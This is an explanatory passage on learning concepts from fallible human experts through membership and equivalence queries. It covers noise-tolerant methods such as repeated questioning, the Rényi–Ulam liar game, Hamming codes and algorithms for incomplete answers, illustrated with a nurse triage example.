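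Asking only about real cases can require more questions, but comparisons can bring the number back down. In the circle example, suppose the expert can say which of two cases lies further towards the positive side of the line. Going around the circle, the cases move towards the positive side for one half and away from it for the other, so each comparison can halve the stretch that contains the furthest case. About ten comparisons find that case among the 1,000, and one ordinary membership query confirms that it is positive. However, the final comparisons are between almost equal cases, which people are likely to find hard. Comparisons also only rank the cases, so the expert still has to label a few to show where "yes" begins.

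A same-group question asks whether two cases belong together, without asking what they are. It suits people who can see a difference but cannot name it. *Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work on crowdsourcing, in which a layperson may find it easier to say whether two birds are the same species than to name a bird's species.

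Asking whether two items belong to the same group takes more questions than asking for each item's name. With a perfect expert, sorting n items into k groups takes n(k − 1) − k(k − 1)/2 same-group questions in the worst case if k is known. For 100 photographs of birds from five species, that is 390 questions, or 485 if the number of species is unknown. Asking for names would take 100. With 390 questions, an interviewer could instead have three or four people name every bird, so the same-group format is worth using only if it is more reliable than that.

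DePavia and colleagues then work out how many extra questions it takes to handle up to ℓ wrong answers, and find that the number depends on the kind of mistake. Guarding against false yeses takes on the order of (n − k)ℓ extra questions, because almost every bird needs several confirmations that it belongs with its group. Guarding against false noes takes on the order of k²ℓ, because each pair of groups needs several confirmations that they differ. In the bird example, n − k is 95 and k² is 25. When there are many items and few groups, an interviewer should therefore worry more about people who lump different things together than about people who split them too finely.

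These guarantees require that errors do not persist when a question is repeated, for instance because a different person answers each time. Suppose exactly two photographs show a wren and nobody knows how many species there are. Only asking whether those two photographs belong together can reveal that they do. If the expert always answers that question wrongly, no other question will expose the mistake. DePavia and colleagues did not measure how often people err on same-group questions, so the claim that these questions are easier is plausible but untested in their work.

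The most ambitious format asks the expert to confirm a general rule, such as "does everyone with a fever and a stiff neck need a doctor?" In the triage example with 20 symptoms, a yes settles 262,144 cases at once, so a wrong yes can cause errors on that scale. To answer well, the nurse has to search for exceptions, and a quick "yes" does not show whether she did. Language models in the expert's role have a related habit of answering "true" to long statements. It is safer to ask for an exception directly, with a request such as "describe a patient with a fever and a stiff neck whom you would send home". If the nurse describes one, the interviewer has a concrete case to check. If she can't, that is only weak evidence for the rule.

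### Experts who have not made up their minds yet

Sometimes the expert cannot answer because they have not yet decided what the concept covers. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Vartanian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other". Most pages are easy, but the person is unsure about one on basketball jerseys and sets it aside. After seeing several similar pages, they eventually decide how to treat all pages about basketball clothing. Kulesza and colleagues had observed this in 2014 in people using an interface designed to support such decisions. For the category "travel", people decided separately about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

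The *oracle epiphany* model divides the cases into a region the expert already understands and several unknown regions. The expert at first answers "I don't know" to questions about an unknown region. But each new case from that region gives them a probability β of an epiphany, after which they can always label every case in it. Only new cases can trigger an epiphany, so the learner cannot force one by repeating a question.

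With one unknown region, the expert needs 1/β cases on average before the epiphany. Huang and colleagues prove that this wait adds at most (3/β) ln(4/δ) questions to the learner's worst-case bound, plus the questions needed to learn the known region first. For β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the average wait is 10 cases and the added term is about 131 questions. The number of extra questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown regions.

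The location of the unknown region determines whether the learner has to wait. In one simulation, the learner looked for a threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the expert was initially unsure about everything between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions rose almost in proportion to 1/β. When the unsure region ran from 0.7 to 0.9, β made no difference, because the learner soon had no reason to ask there. A second simulation, on recognising the digit 5, gave a similar result. If the simulated expert was unsure about 3s, which resemble 5s, and epiphanies were rare, choosing the questions was no better than taking them at random. If the expert was unsure about 1s, choosing the questions always helped a great deal.

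This model departs from persistence because an expert who first says "I don't know" may later be able to give the correct label. A learner that reuses first answers would miss that label, so an interviewer should return to skipped cases later in the session. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing the expert a screenful of unlabelled cases at once, which may bring on the epiphany faster than asking about them one by one. They acknowledge that real people may also start to doubt earlier decisions, which their model does not cover.

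### Trying out a question format

An interviewer can compare formats in a small trial before committing an expert to hundreds of questions.

1. Run the learning algorithm on an invented target, with a program answering, and save the questions. Take about 100 of them for each format. Random cases can mislead here as they do in an audit.
2. Show a few people with the right expertise a varied set of cases, including odd ones, so that they can settle unclear categories first. Then ask the questions, mixed with some whose answers are known. Allow "I don't know", and record how long each answer takes.
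3. Ask the same questions again some weeks later, in a different order. If slips are independent and occur at rate p, two answers to the same yes/no question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so disagreement on 18% of the questions suggests an error rate of 10%. Only the questions with known answers can reveal persistent errors.
4. Check where the omissions and disagreements fall. If they cluster on the cases that separate the rules still in contention, more questions in the same format are unlikely to help.
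5. Run the algorithm again with a program that makes the same kinds of mistakes, in the same places, as the people did. Compare the result with a rule that ignores their answers, as Lang and Baum did with the halfway plane. Drop any format that cannot beat that baseline, and of the rest choose the one that reaches a good rule with the least of the expert's time.

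## Correcting mistakes by repeating and cross-checking questions

Independent errors are the easiest to remove, because the interviewer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Suppose the triage nurse answers any question wrongly with probability p = 0.2. All four answers in the first interview are then correct only 41% of the time, but if p is below one half, enough repeats can bring that figure as close to 100% as the interviewer likes. Sakakibara (1991), in *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise*, turned this into a general technique in which the learning algorithm stays the same but receives majority answers instead of single ones.

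### How many times to ask

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, gives the number of repeats. If the interviewer asks one question r times, a fraction p of the answers will be wrong on average. The majority can be wrong only if that fraction reaches one half, which is ½ − p above its expected value. The probability of this is at most

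e^(−2r(½ − p)²).

An interview with m distinct questions has m chances of a wrong majority, so the probability of any failure is at most m times as large. To keep it below δ, the interviewer needs

r ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2(½ − p)²).

A monotone rule with 50 terms over 20 symptoms can require 1,000 distinct questions. If p = 0.2 and we allow a 5% chance of any failure, the numerator is ln 20,000 ≈ 9.90 and the denominator is 0.18, which gives just over 55. So 56 repeats of each question are enough, or 57 to avoid ties.

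The number of distinct questions has little effect, since a million of them would need only 94 repeats each. The error rate matters far more:

| Probability that one answer is wrong | Repeats per question (1,000 questions, 5% chance of any failure) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 124 |
| 0.4 | 496 |
| 0.45 | 1,981 |

The bottom rows matter because the most informative questions are typically also the most prone to noise, as Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford point out in *Agnostic Active Learning*. An interviewer who measures p on easy questions will repeat the hard ones too few times.

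Hoeffding's inequality also gives somewhat more repeats than necessary. An exact calculation for p = 0.2 gives 35. The interviewer can lower the average further by stopping as soon as one answer is eight ahead of the other. The leading answer is then wrong for about one question in 65,000, and the average question takes only 13 repeats, so the total is about 13,000 answers instead of 57,000.

Few experts would put up with even 13 repeats. Angluin and colleagues recommend the technique for answers that pass through an unreliable medium, where the errors really are independent. Even then, repeating a question is not always possible. They give the example of a robot that maps its surroundings with faulty sensors. Its errors are independent as long as it acts between observations, but acting may move it, so it has no simple way to ask the same question again.

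### A liar with a fixed number of lies

The Rényi–Ulam game replaces the error rate with a fixed number of lies. Alfréd Rényi posed a similar problem before Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* points out that the game is a query-learning problem. If there are a million symptoms and exactly one of them sends a patient to the doctor, asking "is your number in the set H?" is the same as asking about a patient who has exactly the symptoms in H. A game with one lie then uses malicious membership queries with an error budget of ℓ = 1.

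A cautious questioner could ask for each of the 20 binary digits twice, and a third time if the two answers differ. That takes up to 41 questions. To see how far this can improve, suppose a strategy always finds one of N numbers with q questions. For each number, the answerer has q + 1 options, which are to lie at one of the q questions or not at all. Each option produces a different sequence of answers, since at the first point where one option involves a lie and the other does not, the answers to the same question differ. Two different numbers can never produce the same sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. There are only 2^q sequences of q yes/no answers, so

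2^q ≥ N(q + 1).

For a million numbers, q = 24 is too small, because the left side, 2²⁴, is about 16.8 million and the right side is 25 million. With q = 25, the left side is about 33.6 million and the right side is 26 million. So at least 25 questions are necessary.

Twenty-five questions are also sufficient. The number minus one can be written as 20 binary digits. The questioner gives each digit a different label, a string of five 0s and 1s with at least two 1s. There are 26 such labels, enough for all 20 digits. The questioner asks for each digit, then asks five check questions. The first is whether the digits whose labels start with 1 include an odd number of 1s. The other four do the same for the second through fifth positions in the label.

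The questioner then uses the answers about the 20 digits to compute what the five check answers should have been. If all five match, there was no lie. If exactly one fails to match, that check answer was the lie. If two or more fail, the pattern of failures gives the label of the digit that the answerer lied about, and the questioner corrects that digit.

This is a Hamming code, which engineers use to repair corrupted data. Ivan Niven published a solution based on coding theory in 1988, and Krieger notes that it needs at most one question more than the optimum. The questioner can write down all 25 questions in advance. They are all different, so the method still works if the answerer would repeat the lie when asked again.

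For even N, the counting bound gives the exact number of questions needed. For odd N the condition is slightly stricter, N(q + 1) + (q − 1) ≤ 2^q, because no question can split an odd set in half. With three possible diagnoses and one lie, the counting bound allows four questions, but the minimum is five. If the first answer favours two of the diagnoses, each of those is consistent with four sequences of answers to the next three questions, and the remaining diagnosis is consistent with one. That makes nine sequences, but three questions allow only eight.

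In the worst-case analysis, the answerer need not choose a number in advance. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* lets the answerer make up the answers along the way, as long as some number always fits all but at most one of them. Handling more lies takes surprisingly few extra questions. The same counting argument gives a lower bound of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

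These low numbers depend on the kinds of question allowed. In the standard game, the questioner may ask whether the number belongs to any set, including the odd-looking sets behind the five checks. If only questions about single digits are allowed, 41 questions is the best possible, because knowing one digit reveals nothing about the others. Some versions allow only comparisons, such as "is it less than 500,000?"

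Someone interviewing a human expert has less freedom than Ulam's questioner. The triage interviewer can ask only about patients, and the rules in the concept class determine whether the answer about one patient can be used to check the answer about another.

### When the expert repeats the mistake

Suppose the nurse is still wrong on 20% of 1,000 questions, but always gives the same answer to the same question. Asking every question 57 times now leaves all 200 mistakes in place, and each one looks certain because the nurse has repeated it 56 times. Human experts usually make mistakes in this way. Angluin and Slonim make the same point about missing answers in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), since a teacher who doesn't know an answer still won't know it when asked again.

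Repeating a question can fail even when the answers vary. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) studied language models in the expert's role. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating the question 30 times for each number. For several numbers, fewer than half the answers were correct. In such cases, taking more samples makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong.

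Chen and colleagues therefore call an error persistent whenever the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, even if the expert sometimes answers correctly. A majority vote requires p to be below one half for every question, not just on average. They also had the model write a program once and used that program to answer all the questions. This made the answers consistent and lowered the error rate, but any remaining bug gives the same wrong answer every time.

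### Asking about many cases once

An interviewer can still correct persistent errors by asking about many different cases that bear on the same point. Repeating a question gets the same answer, but mistakes about different cases are independent if they occur at random.

Suppose the nurse's rule is still "fever and stiff neck", and the interviewer records 20 symptoms. The nurse has a fixed wrong answer for a random 20% of all possible patients. The interviewer makes up 1,200 patients, tossing a coin to decide each symptom, and asks about each patient once.

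A quarter of these patients should see the doctor. The nurse says yes to 80% of those and to 20% of the others, which gives 35% yeses overall. Among patients with a fever, half should see the doctor, so the share of yeses rises to 50%. It is also 50% among patients with a stiff neck, but it stays at 35% among patients with a cough or any other irrelevant symptom.

The interviewer can therefore set a cutoff at 42.5% and keep the symptoms above it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 530 patients with each symptom are enough to get all 20 decisions right with 95% confidence. Each symptom occurs in about 600 of the 1,200 patients, which is more than enough. The interviewer doesn't need to identify the roughly 240 wrong answers.

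With a perfect expert, Angluin's algorithm would have needed only 20 membership queries to find this term, but a single wrong yes could have led it to the wrong term. Angluin and colleagues observe that algorithms that use answers only to estimate probabilities are generally not very sensitive to small rates of random persistent errors, while algorithms that depend on individual answers may lack this robustness.

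However, the nurse has to judge 1,200 patients with about ten random symptoms each, and people may judge such artificial cases badly. The simple cutoff also works only for a rule with a single term. For more complicated rules, the learner must find out how the symptoms combine.

### Read-once formulas

In *Exact Identification of Read-once Formulas Using Fixed Points of Amplification Functions*, Goldman, Kearns and Schapire (1992) do this for formulas that use each variable at most once. One of their two classes is formulas built from majority gates, which output yes if at least two of their three inputs are yes. For example, a clinic might sort nine symptoms into three groups of three. A group counts as positive if the patient has at least two of its symptoms, and the patient sees a doctor if at least two groups are positive.

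If the learner decides each symptom by a coin toss, the correct answer is yes exactly half the time. The learner then looks only at patients who have one particular symptom. If that symptom is irrelevant, the correct answer is still yes for 50% of them. If t gates lie between the symptom and the final answer, the share rises to ½ + (½)^(t+1), which is 62.5% for the clinic's two layers.

To find the groups, the learner compares sets of three symptoms by the share of patients with all three for whom the correct answer is yes. In the clinic example, this share is 75% if the three symptoms belong to the same group and at least 84% otherwise. It is lowest within a group because two symptoms already make the group positive, so the third has no effect. The learner picks the three symptoms with the lowest share, treats them as a single new variable and repeats the procedure until it has the whole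 formula.

Persistent errors make all these differences smaller without changing their order. Write η₀ for the probability that the expert wrongly says yes and η₁ for the probability that they wrongly say no. If the correct share of yeses is s, the observed share is

s(1 − η₀ − η₁) + η₀.

Every difference shrinks by the factor 1 − η₀ − η₁. The learner doesn't need to know either error rate, only some Δ > 0 for which η₀ + η₁ ≤ 1 − Δ. The number of questions then grows as 1/Δ². With both error rates at 40%, Δ is 0.2 and the bound is 25 times what it would be without errors. The method also works if the expert is wrong about 60% of the patients who should stay home, as long as they are wrong about clearly fewer than 40% of the others. A majority vote over independent repeats would get most of the patients who should stay home wrong.

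The learner is guaranteed to identify the target exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. It uses only membership queries, so nobody has to check a complete hypothesis. Because the questions do not depend on earlier answers, the interviewer could hand over the whole list at once.

The number of questions also includes a factor of 4^h, where h is the number of layers of gates, so the method is efficient only for shallow formulas. The errors must be random. If Kearns and Li's adversary controls a random fraction of the examples, Goldman and colleagues' proof covers a three-layer formula only when that fraction is at most about 0.15%. The learner must also control which cases it sees. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do even slightly better than guessing on these classes when the cases come from an arbitrary distribution.

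### Finite automata

Ron and Rubinfeld did something similar for finite automata, the machines in Angluin's 1987 paper. Their algorithm uses membership queries and tolerates random persistent errors at any fixed rate below one half. Angluin and colleagues explain that it succeeds in the sense of PAC learning under the uniform distribution, so the final automaton may misclassify a small fraction of uniformly random strings.

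A learner cannot be expected to identify every automaton exactly. If two automata disagree about only one string, only the expert's answer about that string can distinguish them. At an error rate of 20%, no further question can raise the learner's reliability above 80%. Shallow read-once formulas avoid this problem because each relevant variable affects the answer in a substantial fraction of cases.

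A learner can check answers about different strings against one another because an automaton has finitely many states. After it reads the beginning of a string, everything it does next depends only on the state it has reached. Two beginnings that lead to the same state must therefore get the same answer for every continuation. Chen and colleagues use this as a statistical test. Their learner attaches the same set of continuations to both beginnings, queries all the resulting strings and counts how often the answers disagree.

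If the error rate is η and both beginnings lead to the same state, the answers disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), just as two independent answers to one question would. At η = 0.2 that is 32%. If the correct answers differ for a fraction d of the continuations, the expected disagreement rises by d(1 − 2η)². For example, if the target is the set of strings with an even number of a's, the beginnings "a" and "aa" need opposite answers for every continuation, so d = 1 and the expected disagreement at η = 0.2 is 68%.

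With 200 continuations and a significance level of 5%, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a tolerance of about 10 percentage points, so the learner treats the two beginnings as different if their answers disagree more than about 42% of the time. This easily separates "a" from "aa", but if the correct answers differ for only 5% of the continuations, the expected disagreement rises by less than two points and the test will usually miss the difference. For these cases, Chen and colleagues assume that equivalence queries are always answered correctly, so a counterexample eventually reveals the difference. Ron and Rubinfeld instead accept a small remaining error.

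### Missing answers are easier than wrong ones

Replacing each "I don't know" with a made-up answer also works when the omissions are random. If the learner chooses these answers by coin toss, an expert who omits a random 40% of answers is equivalent to one who lies about a random 20%. Random omissions are therefore no harder to handle than random persistent lies.

In *Separating Models of Learning with Faulty Teachers*, Feldman, Shah and Wadhwa (2007) prove that learning with random omissions is strictly easier than learning with random persistent lies. Their proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from random examples with noisy labels. Under a parity rule, for example, a patient sees the doctor if they have an odd number of symptoms from some hidden group.

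Parities show why lies can do much more damage than omissions. If every label is correct, each random patient provides one linear equation about the hidden group, and the learner can solve the equations by elimination. If some labels are missing, the learner just needs more patients. Wrong labels do more harm because elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sum of ten labels is wrong about 45% of the time and a sum of twenty about 49%, barely better than guessing at random.

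A learner that can choose its questions avoids this problem. It asks about many random patients, asks about each again with one symptom switched, and compares the two answers. At an error rate of 10%, the answers differ 82% of the time if the symptom belongs to the hidden group and 18% of the time if it doesn't. So the class that separates omissions from lies must be one where choosing questions doesn't help the learner overcome the noise in this way, which rules out the parities themselves.

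The hardness assumption is widely used but unproved. In 2008, *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* described an equivalent problem, decoding random linear codes, as a long-standing open problem in coding theory. The best algorithm then known took on the order of 2^(n/log n) steps for n variables, or about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a thousand symptoms, ignoring constants. An efficient algorithm would invalidate the proof, although omissions might still be easier to handle than lies.

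### Mistakes with a common cause

All the methods for random errors, whether they repeat a question or compare different ones, need the mistakes to be independent, but human mistakes often share a cause, such as fatigue, a misunderstood question or a false belief.

Even a weak correlation between errors greatly reduces the value of additional answers. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of 0.1, then 57 answers carry about as much information about the average as nine independent ones, and no number of answers carries more than ten independent ones would. An interviewer who repeats questions should therefore spread them over several days, so that one bad afternoon does not affect every answer.

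A false belief is harder to deal with, because it can produce answers that are perfectly consistent with each other. Suppose the nurse has learned the wrong rule and sends patients to the doctor if they have a fever and a *cough*. The interviewer again asks about 1,200 random patients. The nurse is wrong about a quarter of them, wrongly saying no to half of the patients who should see the doctor and yes to a sixth of the others. These two error rates add up to two thirds. If the errors were random, that would be within the limit set by Goldman and colleagues.

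But the share of yeses is now 50% among patients with a cough and 25% among patients with a stiff neck. The interviewer confidently adopts "fever and cough", and every further answer from this nurse supports it, because the answers are the same as they would be if that rule were correct. To discover the mistake, the interviewer needs evidence that does not come from the nurse's belief, such as the later diagnosis of a patient the nurse would have sent home.

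## Learning when the expert sometimes says "I don't know"

Unlike an expert with a false belief, one who says "I don't know" shows the interviewer where their knowledge stops. Angluin and colleagues model such an expert with the *limited membership query*, which gets either a correct answer or an omission, so the interviewer can trust every yes and every no. An adversary chooses which queries go unanswered, within the error budget ℓ, and the omissions are persistent, so repeating a query doesn't help.

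An "I don't know" still causes trouble because the algorithm from the triage interview relies on a single answer for each symptom. If the learner guesses the missing answer, a wrong guess does the same damage as a lie.

### Whether the unanswered cases have a right answer

*Randomly Fallible Teachers* gives the example of someone teaching a computer to recognise verbs, who comes to the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team". "Running" is a verb if Tom is on his way back, but not if running back is the position he plays. Without more context, neither the teacher nor anyone else could answer. The nurse's case is different, because the patient she can't classify either needs a doctor or doesn't, and she doesn't know which.

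Angluin and colleagues define a standard of success for each situation. Under *nonstrict identification*, the final hypothesis must agree with the target on every case except possibly those the expert left unanswered. An equivalence query therefore returns yes if the hypothesis is wrong only about unanswered cases, and any counterexample must be a case that the expert can classify. Under *strict identification*, the hypothesis must be right about every case, and a counterexample may be one that the expert left unanswered.

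Nonstrict identification suits a domain where borderline cases have no right answer, such as a shape halfway between a 5 and a 7. Strict identification suits triage, but it needs a reliable way to check cases the expert can't answer. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes a setting with such a check. The learner predicts the outcome of each case, then sees the true outcome, and can consult a fallible teacher between predictions. In a clinic, the true outcome might be the final diagnosis.

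An interviewer who settles for the nonstrict standard should keep a list of the cases the expert did not answer. The finished rule gives a yes or no for those cases too, and without the list its users cannot tell which of its answers are arbitrary.

The same concept classes are learnable in polynomial time under either standard. To turn a nonstrict method into a strict one, the learner runs it until the check returns a counterexample that the expert had left unanswered, then records the correct label and starts again. Each restart supplies one missing label, so the total work grows by a factor of roughly ℓ.

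### Searching around a gap

For monotone DNF, Angluin and colleagues use a procedure called Delimit in place of the step that reduces a counterexample to a term. Their worked example has the target "x1 and x2" and starts from 1111, so we can treat it as another interview with the triage nurse, whose rule is "fever and stiff neck" and who now sometimes answers "I don't know".

| Case asked about | Nurse's answer | What the learner does |
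|---|---|---|
| 0111 | no | keeps the fever |
| 1011 | I don't know | leaves the stiff neck undecided |
| 1101 | yes | drops the cough and continues from 1101 |
| 0101 | no | keeps the fever |
| 1001 | I don't know | leaves the stiff neck undecided |
| 1100 | I don't know | leaves the rash undecided |

The ordinary algorithm would now be stuck. Patient 1101 should see the doctor, and none of the three patients with one symptom fewer got a yes, but the true term could be behind one of the omissions. (It is, at 1100.)

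Delimit therefore searches downward through the unanswered patients, asking about every patient with one symptom fewer than an unanswered one. The nurse doesn't know about 1000 or 0100, and she says no to 0001 and 0000. If she had said yes to any patient, the learner would have moved to that patient and restarted the search. She didn't, so the term must be 1101 or one of the four unanswered patients below it (1100, 1001, 1000 and 0100).

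The learner then searches upward to shorten this list. Because the rule is monotone, the learner can rule out a candidate if anyone above it got a no. It discards 0100, which lies below 0101, who got a no. To test 1000, it asks about 1010. Suppose the nurse says no, so the learner discards 1000 too. The learner also asks about 1110, who lies above 1100, and gets a yes. Candidates 1101, 1100 and 1001 remain.

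The full procedure includes a shortcut. If the nurse answers no for 0111, then nobody without a fever needs the doctor, so the learner skips 0101, 0100, 0001 and 0000. With the shortcut, this run takes eight membership queries, compared with four for a nurse without gaps.

The learner cannot tell which of the three candidates is right, so it adds them all to its hypothesis. Patient 1101 already satisfies the term for 1100, so the hypothesis amounts to "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x4)". It is wrong about only two patients, 1001 and 1011, and the nurse answered "I don't know" about both. Under the nonstrict standard, the next equivalence query gets a yes, which ends the interview. Under the strict standard, the learner receives one of the two patients as a counterexample. It deletes every term that covers that patient, here "x1 and x4", and the following equivalence query gets a yes.

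Unlike the algorithm in the first triage interview, this one can delete terms as well as add them. It never deletes a correct term, because a correct term covers nobody who should stay home.

### What the gaps cost

With n variables, m terms in the target and ℓ omissions, the method needs at most n(m + ℓ) limited membership queries. It also needs m + 1 equivalence queries under the nonstrict standard. Under the strict standard, it needs m + ℓ + 1, since each omission can put one wrong term into the hypothesis.

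Each omission adds at most n questions because each patient has exactly n neighbours who differ in one symptom. When the expert can't answer about a patient, the learner may ask about all of that patient's neighbours, but it must already have asked about one of them to reach the patient. That leaves at most n − 1 new questions, plus the one that went unanswered.

For 20 symptoms, five terms and three omissions, the limit is 160 membership queries, plus 6 or 9 equivalence queries. Without omissions, the limits would be 100 and 6. The interviewer does not have to guess ℓ in advance, because the procedure never uses it and the limit counts only the omissions that occur. The interviewer could instead invent answers for the gaps and use a method that tolerates lies, but such methods need more questions.

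If the rule is a single term and the nonstrict standard is good enough, the learner doesn't need equivalence queries. It runs Delimit from the patient with every symptom and collects the patients it meets on the way up for whom the expert answers yes. The symptoms that all these patients share form the rule. In the triage run, these patients are 1101, 1110 and 1111, who share only the fever and the stiff neck. The method takes at most nℓ + n + 1 questions.

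The method can spend up to n questions on every omission, and Angluin and colleagues show that an adversary can force a learner to spend close to that many. Suppose the rule requires a particular 18 of 20 symptoms. If the nurse could answer every question, the learner would find the rule in about 20 questions, one for each patient who lacks a single symptom. But if she cannot answer about those 20 patients or about the one who has every symptom, the learner has to look among the 190 patients who lack exactly two. Only one of them should see the doctor, and each "no" eliminates only one candidate, so the search can take 189 questions. That is about nine questions for each of the 21 omissions, and the method's limit for this case is 441 questions in total.

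For rules with at most k terms, the learner can also learn from limited membership queries alone, because it can test its own hypothesis. It checks the patients whom the hypothesis would send home but would send to the doctor if they had any one more symptom. If the hypothesis wrongly sends anyone home, it also wrongly sends home at least one of these patients, because the rule is monotone. With n symptoms, there are at most nᵏ such patients. For 20 symptoms, this bound is 400 for two terms but 3.2 million for five, which is more than the number of possible patients, so the guarantee is useful only for rules with very few terms.

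### A few gaps in the wrong place

Delimit works only for monotone formulas, but a cruder method covers every class that a learner can identify from correct answers. Whenever the expert says "I don't know", the learner splits into two copies, one that assumes the answer is yes and one that assumes it is no. The copies share a record of all answers so that they never repeat a question. One of the copies must have guessed every missing answer correctly, and the equivalence queries show which.

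If the original method needs q queries, this one needs at most 2^ℓ(q − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1. For the rule with 20 symptoms and five terms, q is 106. With three omissions (ℓ = 3), the limit is 834 queries, five times as many as Delimit needs. With ten, it would be about 99,000.

For some classes, no method can do much better. Angluin and colleagues prove this with a variant of a class called ADDRESSING, which works like a search for a document in an archive. Suppose the document is in one of the boxes in an archive of 1,024 rooms, with 11 boxes in each room. The interviewer can ask the archivist for any of the ten binary digits of the room number, or whether the document is in a particular box. If the archivist knows everything, the interviewer needs at most 20 questions, ten to find the room and up to ten to find the box.

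Now suppose the archivist has forgotten the room number but will check any box on request. Each "no" rules out only one box. Equivalence queries don't help, because each must name a complete location and the archivist can reply that the document isn't in that box. In the worst case, the interviewer needs 11,263 queries.

The archivist failed to answer only ten of the 11,274 possible membership queries in this archive, yet the interview became more than five hundred times longer. By contrast, ten omissions about a monotone rule with 20 symptoms would add at most 200 membership queries. The damage therefore depends less on the number of omissions than on whether other questions can recover the same information. An interviewer would do well to start with the questions on which everything else depends, because there is then still time to look for a catalogue if the expert cannot answer them.

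Angluin and colleagues also note that the learner no longer needs exponentially many queries if it can propose any set in an equivalence query. In the archive, the learner could propose the impossible hypothesis that every digit of the room number is 0 and the document is in no box. The counterexample must then be either a digit that is really 1 or the right box. After at most eleven such counterexamples, the learner knows where the document is. This works only if whoever checks the hypotheses knows the location and is willing to correct an impossible hypothesis.

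### Gaps that fall at random

*Randomly Fallible Teachers* assumes that the gaps in the expert's knowledge are random, not chosen by an adversary. Each possible case independently has probability p of being one the expert can never answer. The paper acknowledges that real gaps may well cluster near the border of the concept, but random gaps are much easier to analyse.

A learner can still learn a monotone rule when the expert answers "I don't know" to many questions. Suppose the learner knows that patient 1111 should see the doctor, and the true term is 1100. The two patients in between, 1110 and 1101, should both get a yes, and the learner needs only one yes to make progress. If half of all answers are missing at random, the nurse leaves both patients unanswered only a quarter of the time. When the learner is further from the term, more patients lie in between, so it is less likely that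 all of them go unanswered.

The algorithm searches up to d symptoms below the current patient. If a true term is further away than that, at least 2^(d+1) − 2 of the patients in that range should get a yes, and the learner gets stuck only if all of them go unanswered. When it finds no yes, it adds the current patient and every patient who got "I don't know" to the hypothesis as terms, and later counterexamples remove the wrong ones. The hypothesis then covers every patient who should have got a yes and didn't, so a later counterexample that the hypothesis misses can never lead the learner back to them. Missing answers in one round therefore don't affect the chance of getting stuck in the next.

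When half the answers are missing, d = 1 is enough for each round to find a new term with probability at least one half. The expected number of queries then grows as mn², compared with about mn for a perfect expert. The search has to go deeper as more answers are missing. With 20 symptoms, the learner may have to look at 20 patients at a step when 50% of answers are missing, 210 at 70% (d = 2), and 6,195 at 90% (d = 4). Delimit would be a poor choice here because its downward search has no depth limit and, with so many gaps, could grow exponentially with the length of the terms.

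The same algorithm works with a nurse who sometimes wrongly says no but never wrongly says yes, because the learner treats every no as "I don't know". It does not work if the nurse sometimes wrongly says yes, because one false yes leads the search below the true term.

Later work raised the share of missing answers that a learner can tolerate. *How Many Missing Answers Can Be Tolerated by Query Learners?* (Simon, 2004) gives an algorithm for monotone DNF that handles more than 60% missing answers and is as efficient as the classical algorithm with a perfect expert. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership* (Bshouty and Eiron, 2002) allows almost all answers to be missing. Its expected number of queries is on the order of (mn/(1 − p))², where m is the number of terms, n the number of symptoms and p the share of missing answers. For five terms, 100 symptoms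 and 90% missing answers, that is 25 million before constant factors. No person could answer that many, though it is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patients.

They also explain why we shouldn't expect much more tolerance than this. If the expert answered so rarely that a polynomial number of questions would probably produce no answer at all, a successful learner would in effect be learning from equivalence queries alone, which Angluin's 1990 theorem rules out for monotone DNF. The tolerance also extends to some non-monotone rules, in which symptoms may count against seeing the doctor as well as for it. Goldman and Mathais, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, give a polynomial algorithm for DNF formulas with k terms.

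However, some classes remain hard to learn even when the missing answers are random. Suppose an archive has 2²⁰ rooms with one box in each, so that 20 binary digits identify a box. If the archivist has forgotten a random half of the digits, about a thousand boxes typically remain, and the interviewer has to try them one by one. Simon proves that in general no method for random omissions can do substantially better than trying all the possible answers to the unanswered questions. He also constructs a class that is easy to learn from a perfect expert, but for which membership queries become useless even if only a 1/poly(n) fraction of the answers is missing.

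Even for monotone DNF, the tolerance depends on the missing answers being scattered at random. A random half of the answers is enough to learn the rule, but three quarters may not help if an adversary chooses them. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes an adversary who withholds the quarter of the answers about patients who have both x1 and x2. If every term of the rule contains both symptoms, all the other patients should stay home, so the nurse's answers about them don't help the learner find the rest of the rule. The learner must then rely on equivalence queries alone, which can take exponential time.

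A real expert could easily have this second kind of gap. A nurse who has never worked on a ward where patients have both symptoms would answer "I don't know" for exactly that quarter of the cases. An interviewer should check whether the unanswered cases have something in common before relying on the results for random omissions.

### Ignorance with a pattern

If the gaps do have a pattern, the learner can try to learn that too. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994) require the learner to reproduce both what the expert knows and where that knowledge ends, so its final hypothesis sorts cases into yes, no and unknown. In return, the expert may not say "I don't know" when earlier answers already imply the answer.

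The nurse in the Delimit run broke this rule. She said no to 0101, a patient with a stiff neck and a rash, but didn't know about 0100, who has only the stiff neck. A consistently ignorant nurse would have said no to both, and the learner would not have had to discard any impossible candidates on its way up. People may well overlook such implications, but for monotone rules the interviewer can work them out from the record and fill in the missing answers without asking the expert.

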